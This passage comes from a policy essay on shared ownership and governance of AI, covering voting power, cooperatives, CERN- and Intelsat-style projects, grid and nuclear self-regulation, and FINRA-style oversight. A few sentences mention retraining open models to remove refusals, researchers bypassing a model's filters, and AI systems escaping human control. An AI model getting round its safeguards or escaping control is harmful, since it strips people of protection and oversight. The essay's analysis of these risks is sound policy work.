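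The other members accepted these terms because they were temporary. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT and made it easier to set up regional systems. Intelsat then had to compete with domestic and regional satellites, and eventually with fibre-optic cables. Its rules required it to charge everyone the same prices, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries got the lower prices too. The rich members lost interest in supporting this arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

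### Why votes are not power

Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51. A member is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member.

| Coalition | Total votes | Passes? | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Yes | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Yes | Both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Yes | Only the member with 50 |
| 49 and 1 | 50 | No | None |

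The member with 50 votes is decisive three times, and the other two are decisive once each. The member with 49 votes has paid for nearly half the project but has no more power than the member with one vote. Lionel Penrose proposed measuring power this way in 1946, and John Banzhaf did so independently in 1965.

The majority required affects how much power each member has. If three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a proposal needs 67, the two larger members have to agree with each other, so they are equally powerful and the smallest has no power. Luxembourg was in the same position as the smallest member in the early European Economic Community. From 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 votes. Because the other countries all had an even number of votes, they could never total exactly 11,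 so Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome.

The count treats every coalition as equally likely, which is rarely true of countries. Canada, for example, may side with the United States far more often than China does. But a country can use the count to check a treaty before signing, because it doesn't require predicting who will side with whom.

### Proposals for AI

#### Compute cooperatives

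A compute cooperative would buy or rent chips for its members, who would pay an entry fee and an hourly charge and have one vote each. The nearest existing examples are university consortia. Five universities in Massachusetts share a data centre that opened in Holyoke in 2012 and cost about $95 million, but they put their own machines in it. Members of New York's Empire AI also share the chips. Columbia, Cornell, New York University and others set it up in 2024 with over $400 million, of which about $275 million came from the state. The state probably has more influence than any single university because of its contribution.

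#### Data cooperatives and trusts

In a data trust, people give control of their data to a trustee who has a legal duty to act in their interest and decides who may use the data. Garrido-Merchán explains that the members of a data cooperative own the organisation that looks after and analyses the data, much as customers own a credit union. The members or their elected board decide who may use it. People join a trust or cooperative by contributing data, and fees from researchers or companies can cover the costs. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA lets people store their health data and choose which studies may use it.

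These organisations are better at setting conditions than at earning money for their members. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit had around 73 million daily users at the time, so a cooperative of those users would have received about 80 cents per member per year.

#### A "CERN for AI"

The most detailed European design is *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. It would leave final control with the member countries and add two independent expert boards, one to keep the work true to its mission and one for scaling and deployment. The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and later members could join at lower tiers with less access to sensitive technology. The same think tank's *CERN for AI* calls for €30–35 billion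 over three years and would accept private money after screening the donors.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a much smaller project, a planned nonprofit laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with over €1 billion for its first phase. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) says private partners, including the chip designer AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The countries plan to add 100 million chip-hours a year from public machines. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, some of the private contribution will be computing time and engineering help, and the partners have not said how much will be cash.

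The countries would own the laboratory through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for projects by at least three EU member states. The European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* explains that the founders write the consortium's rules on contributions and votes, but member states must hold most of the votes, and other member states can join on fair terms at any time. The laboratory's managers would choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

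EFAI is more like CERN than the European Commission's RAISE scheme is. RAISE launched in October, and the Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) describes it as a collection of pledges from organisations such as Nvidia and Google DeepMind to give researchers models, computing time and data. The AI professor Holger Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens had already warned against diluting the idea of a CERN for AI. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they call for a single research centre with CERN's independence and long-term public funding.

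#### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. It describes the plan as work in progress and many of the details as probably wrong.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join. Other governments, including China's, and large companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but the companies would have no vote.

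Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop its models. Non-member countries that kept to the training limit would get some of the profits and limited access to the models, and countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

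### Raising the money

Rural cooperatives could borrow for decades because their poles and wires lasted for decades. Repaying a $1 billion loan at 2% interest costs $40 million a year over 35 years, but $212 million a year over five years, roughly the life of a chip. A compute cooperative would therefore need over five times as much from its members each year, and would have to borrow again for new chips after five years.

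A cooperative also could not sell votes to outside investors and remain a cooperative. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At roughly $25,000 per chip, which is consistent with the earlier estimate for a public provider, matching that would cost over $40 billion, or more than $40 million each for a thousand universities. They could easily afford a cluster for running open models, which is probably the best use of a cooperative.

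Governments can raise more. The Centre for Future Generations' proposed budget for a "CERN for AI" is €10–12 billion a year, about eight times CERN's, but less than 0.1% of the EU's annual output. Even that might not have been enough to catch up. The Centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, which contain two AI processors each. Together they equal roughly a million H100s, well short of OpenAI's total.

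EFAI's 100 million chip-hours would keep about 11,400 chips busy all year. It plans to work on subjects such as models of the physical world and new learning methods, which may take too long to interest investors and too much computing for a university. It does not intend to match the leading companies' language models. Libnanews points out that, for the most demanding experiments, it matters whether the countries can provide enough chips in one place at the same time. A thousand chips in each of eleven countries would be much less useful for such experiments than 11,000 in one data centre.

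An Intelsat for AGI would cost far more than the original. Forethought expects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% share equally, each would owe about $19 billion for one such run, or roughly 7% of New Zealand's annual output. Most of the money therefore has to come from a few large countries, which will want votes in return.

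### Whether the largest member dominates

Forethought's plan would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide every ordinary question by itself. Forethought accepts this because it doubts that the United States would join on weaker terms, and because the alternative is probably an American project in which other countries have no say.

Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These conditions would limit American power, but the draft treaty at the end of the plan includes only the first. It also leaves unclear whether non-voting shares count towards the total. Suppose companies buy the whole 23% as non-voting shares and all other shares carry votes. If the total includes only voting shares, the United States has 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and can make major decisions alone.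 If the total includes all shares, the United States also needs nearly 15 of the 25 points held by other countries. The treaty should restore the founders' condition, because otherwise the counting method could remove the only check on American power.

CERN gives each country one vote, which prevents a large member from dominating but can leave it dissatisfied. Tri-State, a power cooperative, gave each member one board seat, including United Power, which bought nearly a fifth of its power. United Power left because it could not outvote the others. CERN limits the harm from a departure by capping each country's contribution at a quarter of the budget. A frontier AI project could copy the cap only if several countries were willing to pay nearly as much as the United States.

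A donor can also have influence without votes. The countries will own EFAI's laboratory, but private partners are supplying most of its announced resources. AMD could not outvote Luxembourg, but if the laboratory's managers hope AMD will give again, they may hesitate to choose research that works better on Nvidia's chips. CERN accepts private donations for particular projects, but it has less of this problem because its member states pay for its regular budget. EFAI could reduce the problem by getting the whole five-year commitment in writing before choosing its projects.

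### Leaving with the technology

When United Power left Tri-State, it could not take a share of the power stations with it, so the dispute was about money. A member leaving an AI project could take a complete copy of the weights without depriving the others of theirs, but they would then face a new competitor that had paid only part of the cost. Allowing every member to do this gives each a reason to leave as soon as training ends and let the others pay for the next model, while forbidding it means a country might pay for ten years and leave with nothing it can use on its own.

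Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions, and some of them later took part in regional systems that competed with it. This competition was good for customers, but it also shows why a project seeking a monopoly on AGI would restrict copying.

Forethought proposes that the project own the models. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them. The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits the key rather than the file. Just as two points determine a straight line but one does not, the method hides the key in a curve that any six points determine, while five reveal nothing about the key. Each founder would hold one point.

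This protects a stored file better than a model in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a government that seized the building might get them without the other founders' points. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, so Forethought wants the leaders of all the founding countries to have access to switches that shut down the data centres. It does not say whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, New Zealand, with about 2% of the shares, could stop the whole project, which is far more power than its votes would give it.

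The draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal. International law generally does not let a country leave such a treaty unless the members intended to allow it, but that rule would be hard to enforce against the United States. If the United States left anyway, it would still have half the data centres and probably the company that built the model on its territory, while New Zealand would have one useless piece of a key.

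A fairer rule would let a departing member keep the model versions finished while it was paying, charge it for its share of the debts, as FERC did, and exclude it from later versions. That would work for models that are safe to copy. EFAI has not yet decided on licences, but it could avoid most of the problem by publishing its models, much as CERN put the web's software in the public domain in 1993. Countries would then get the weights whether or not they were members, and members would pay for a say in the research and for their scientists' time on the machines.

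## Coordination among many holders and the problem of dangerous uses

A laboratory that publishes its model weights, as EFAI might, gives a working copy to every country, company and hobbyist that wants one, including anyone planning to attack a hospital's computers. Keeping the weights private reduces the number of holders, but several companies would still run frontier models. In both cases, the holders have to coordinate without a common owner.

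### Many centres under shared rules

In the mid-twentieth century, American reformers wanted to merge the overlapping counties, school districts and police forces around each large city into one government. Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband), Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren disagreed in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They described such an area as a polycentric political system, one with many formally independent centres of decision-making. *Polycentrism* quotes their explanation that the centres "take each other into account" when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to central bodies to settle conflicts.

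Independent bodies that do not coordinate are fragmented rather than polycentric. When much of central Baltimore burned in 1904, fire crews came from Washington, Philadelphia and elsewhere, but many of their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. The fire departments would have been polycentric if they had shared a common hose fitting, an agreement on who helps whom and a forum for settling costs. Each city could still have run its own department.

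Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) lists three conditions for a polycentric system to work efficiently: the size of each unit has to match the reach of the service it provides, the units have to cooperate where they all benefit, and they need a way to resolve disputes. Ostrom admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the general rules that hold the centres together. Aligica and Tarko's *Polycentricity* includes an overarching set of rules in its definition of the term. The centres can also check one another, as when a court overrules a mayor, because no single office has final authority over the use of force.

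The general evidence for polycentric governance is thin. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Understanding the difficulties investigating polycentric governance*, rigorous studies of its causes and effects were still rare sixty years after the 1961 article. McGinnis quotes that article's statement that whether the decision-making centres form a system is an empirical question in each case. Economists have measured what coordination achieves in the electricity industry.

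### Operators that own no power stations

In 1999 the American grid had 98 control areas. In most of them, one utility owned the lines and the power stations and decided which stations ran. By 2012, 60 of these areas had handed control of their lines to an independent operator, which directs power stations that it does not own. The stations bid to supply electricity for the next day, and the operator accepts the cheapest bids that will meet expected demand. If a line is full, the operator uses a more expensive station on the other side of it.

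Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts. One company wants to send 150 megawatts east and another wants to send 80 west. The first company, knowing only about its own deal, would conclude that the line can't carry 150 megawatts. An operator who sees both requests can approve them, because the flows partly cancel and the line carries only 70.

*Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022) reports the 5% fall in production costs mentioned earlier. Areas traded 25% more electricity with each other, and their savings from trade rose by 55%. The extra cost of running uneconomical stations fell by 16%. A draft of the study puts the total saving at about $4.9 billion a year, based on 2012 figures.

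Changes of ownership are unlikely to explain the savings, because utilities had finished most of their power station sales by 2001 and the typical area switched to an independent operator in 2005. So the study is good evidence that a coordination rule can save billions of dollars by itself. But it covers only the first two years after each switch, and it measures the cost of producing electricity rather than what households paid.

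Electric utilities had to coordinate because their lines were connected. AI laboratories have no such physical connection, so an operator for chips, similar to a grid operator, would need a law or a contract to require them to participate.

### How reliability rules became binding

Connected utilities share power, but a fault in one can also spread to the others. In November 1965 a blackout hit 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Congress considered a reliability law but did not pass it, and in 1968 the industry set up its own council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

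NERC's rules were voluntary. After New York City's blackout in 1977, Congress let the government propose standards, but these would have been voluntary too, and the government never proposed any. NERC's board said in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory. In 1997 a government task force and a NERC-appointed panel both called for a law, according to NERC's *Milestones*.

On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and its operators did not realise what was happening as three main lines touched trees and shut down. The failure spread across eight states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power, some for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the American cost at $4–10 billion. Its first recommendation was mandatory rules with substantial penalties. The task force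 also found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts, as ACHR News (2004) reports, so the industry already knew what could go wrong.

Congress passed the law in 2005. The first 83 standards became binding on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. NERC writes the standards, the federal energy regulator FERC approves them, and either can enforce them (FERC, 2020). FERC ordered significant improvements to 56 of the first 83 standards, which the industry had drafted (FERC, 2007).

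NERC therefore had expert staff and written rules for 39 years before it could punish anyone under American law. Even binding rules cover only the dangers that someone has written into them. After a severe freeze in 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended that power stations in Texas prepare for extreme cold, but no binding national standard followed. Another freeze in February 2021 knocked out many of the state's power stations, and more than 200 people died.

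### Inspection by other companies

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the American companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The teams include engineers on loan from other companies. INPO grades the plants and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives but not with the public. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

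The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why the companies accepted this. Another serious accident might have closed every reactor in the country, so each company depended on the worst-run plant. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following years. Federal rules also became stricter after the accident, so we cannot attribute the whole decline to INPO.

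Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and the owner's top managers left the following year. INPO and the federal regulator also both missed damage at Davis-Besse, a FirstEnergy plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid.

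AI laboratories might also suffer together if one of them caused a disaster, which gives them a reason to inspect each other. But reactor owners in the 1980s mostly sold power in separate territories, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn a lot about its next model. Permanent inspectors who don't work for any laboratory would avoid this problem, although they might know less about the newest methods.

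### More holders, more chances of disaster

Better coordination does not remove the main safety objection to spreading control. Call anyone who can run a dangerous system without somebody else's permission a holder. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder independently has a 1% chance of a dangerous use each year, the chance of at least one in a year is 4.9% with five holders and 39.5% with fifty. With five holders, the chance would also reach 39.5% over ten years. For fifty holders to be as safe as five, each of the fifty would have to reduce its own annual risk to about 0.1%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

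Real holders also differ in how careful they are, and the most careless one can do the damage. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, which arises even when everyone means well. Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they judge independently, there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes it.

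Publishing a model's weights makes these problems worse. The developer does not know how many holders there are, users can retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the copies or force users to install a correction. If a government discovers the danger a month after publication, there is nobody it can order to stop the model's use.

Having more independent groups makes it more likely that at least one fails, even though, as noted in the discussion of nested institutions, they rarely all fail at once. In an example from the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, three fishing authorities on one coast each have a one-in-ten chance of adopting a bad rule. The chance that at least one of them does is 27%. A bad fishing rule damages only one stretch of coast, but an engineered pathogen would spread everywhere, even if only one group failed to prevent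 its release.

### One holder with nobody to check it

Having only one holder creates a different danger. That holder might use the system to spy on opponents or rig an election, and nobody else would have a comparable system to detect or resist it. Even an honest holder could overlook a fault. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, where outsiders can challenge mistakes.

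A simple model can combine the two dangers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single holder has a 16% yearly chance of seriously abusing its power or failing unchecked, and that this chance is inversely proportional to the number of holders.

| Holders | Abuse or unchecked failure | Total if p is 1% | Total if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 17% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 4% | 7.9% | 4.4% |
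| 16 | 1% | 15.9% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 39.8% | 5.2% |

The best number of holders is roughly the square root of 16%/p, where 16% is the chance that a single holder abuses its power and p is the chance that any one holder causes a disaster. That gives 4 holders when p is 1% and about 13 when p is 0.1%. If a single holder were no more likely to abuse its power than to cause a disaster, the best number would be one. People who accept this formula can therefore disagree about whether to spread control because they estimate these probabilities differently.

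The model assumes that additional holders check each other, but five laboratories that rent chips from the same cloud company, or obey the same government, may provide hardly any check. It also keeps p fixed, although a race among many laboratories could make each one more careless and shared inspections could make each one safer. Finally, it treats both outcomes as equally bad, but someone who expects voters or courts to remove an abusive owner within a few years will worry more about pathogens, while someone who expects the abuse to last for generations will worry more about concentration. If AI systems might escape human control, each additional holder also adds another chance of escape.

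Spreading ownership does not have to create more holders in this sense. If nine countries jointly own one laboratory and keep its weights in one well-guarded data centre, a thief has one target. If no country can act alone, they can check one another almost as well as nine separate owners could. Giving each country its own copy would help that country if the others abused their power, but it would also create nine targets.

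### Restricting only the dangerous functions

Most users never need a model's most dangerous abilities. Tiered access gives everyone the ordinary functions and limits the risky ones to users who pass a check. Anthropic's public Fable 5 and its less restricted partner version, Mythos 5, worked this way. With tiered access, a bank's security team can look for flaws in its own software with a tool that an anonymous customer cannot use.

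This works only while the weights stay private and the filters can't be bypassed. Amazon's researchers got around Fable's filters, as the section on duties to serve described. Open models also catch up, usually within three to eight months by the estimates given earlier. That delay is valuable for software because defenders can use the better model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. It helps less against biological weapons because human vulnerability to disease can't be patched the way software can.

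Tiers also leave the developer to decide who gets the strongest tools. This reduces misuse but increases the developer's power, especially if it can turn down competitors. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the company would limit that power. A small hospital might still fail the checks because it has no security staff, even though it needs the help more than a bank does. It could hire an approved security firm to use the tool on its behalf.

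### Licensed holders

Licences can lower the risk from each holder while keeping several holders. In the table, sixteen holders at 0.1% are safer than four at 1%. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes common rules for any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models reach. These developers' models would have to pass safety tests before anyone used them, including the developer's own staff. The safety officers who sign off the tests could need personal licences, which they could take to another employer but could lose for approving something they should not have.

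Licensing can also protect existing licence holders from competition. Thomas replies that taking part costs very little compared with frontier computing. That is convincing for a company training a frontier model, but it would no longer be true if the threshold later fell to include university laboratories.

Thomas proposes a register of open-weight models that have passed publicly funded tests. Companies could offer only registered models, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not retrained them to weaken the safeguards. He accepts that some individuals would evade the rule, but says that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. The register could therefore reduce everyday harms considerably. It would do much less to prevent a rare catastrophe, which one person with an unregistered copy could cause. The most dangerous models therefore have to be tested before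 anyone publishes their weights.

### An industry body under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who must join it and pay for it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, the laboratories would fund the body, which would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

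Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed the idea within days, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still described Hassabis's plan as one of several proposals.

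Thomas fills in details the plan left open. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. With that split, industry members would need the support of at least two independents to win a vote. New independent members would need majority support from both groups. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for the staff, so no single laboratory could threaten to withdraw its money. This protection is limited, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell much of the computing power and also own laboratories or stakes in them.

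The supervisor's powers matter at least as much as the board. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a given subject, but Thomas says FERC cannot impose consequences if the standard is inadequate. The SEC can change FINRA's rules itself. Thomas would let an AI supervisor request a rule by a deadline and write the rule itself if the industry body failed to produce a good one. Companies would then have a reason to write a serious rule before the supervisor stepped in.

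Competitors who agree to slow down would normally risk breaking antitrust law, so Thomas wants an exemption for coordination on safety. The exemption would have to be narrow, because an agreement to delay a dangerous model also keeps older models profitable for longer, and companies could be tempted to judge new models dangerous whenever their profits fell.

#### Lina Khan's objection

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, opposes letting AI companies regulate themselves. She was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to Trump's promise of "tremendous self-regulation", and did not discuss FINRA. Her main example is Meta, which began overseeing its own conduct around 2018. She thinks Meta did this mostly to avoid government scrutiny, and says juries later heard evidence that the company had concealed serious harm to children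 and teenagers.

She points out that laws on defective products, negligence and deceptive practices already apply to AI companies, and she wants prosecutors to use them. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

NERC's first 39 years support her case against voluntary rules. They are weaker evidence against a supervised body, because NERC went on to write binding standards once a government agency could reject its work. Liability for harm could exist alongside a supervised body, since an injured person's right to sue does not depend on who wrote the safety rules.

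Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA enforces nearly a century of securities law, whereas AI has no comparable set of laws, so an industry body would be writing many of the basic rules itself. They also quote the advocacy group Better Markets, which sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight. They want a new expert agency with powers over safety, competition and data.

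Thomas replies that a private body could pay the roughly $1 million a year that good AI engineers cost, which Congress does not let civil servants earn. Thomas also argues that the president, who can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, could not dismiss a private board. The point about pay is strong, but the one about independence is weaker because the supervisor would have to approve every new rule, and a president who controls the supervisor could block them. The best arrangement would probably be for a law to set the basic duties and an industry body to write the technical tests.

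### Who can step in

In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers argues that communities could not run a network of small shared models by voluntary agreement alone. Somebody has to pay for the chips, set technical standards and settle disputes over data. As Belshaw summarises the argument in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, decentralisation needs a framework that can coordinate local groups and "step in when things go wrong".

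Chalmers would limit that framework to securing frontier weights and restricting dangerous capabilities, which he leaves to governments acting alone or together. He opposes a single set of rules for everything else and would leave most decisions about use to people who know the field. A medical board could refuse to certify clinics that use an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge those clinics more, and a hospital could decline to buy the tool. An AI company would then have to satisfy several institutions, so capturing one would not be enough.

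One reader of the essay objected that a profession might call a tool unsafe because it threatens jobs. Having several institutions helps, since an insurer gains nothing from protecting a radiologist's job. Chalmers admits that none of these checks changes who makes the most powerful models.

An authority can step in only if there is something it can switch off. When demand threatens to bring down the grid, an operator can order power cuts in some areas to save the rest. A government can order a laboratory to suspend a model, as the June order against Anthropic showed, or order a cloud company to stop a customer's job. But it cannot switch off copies that people have downloaded to their own machines, so for open weights it has to intervene before publication, when it knows least about what the model can do.
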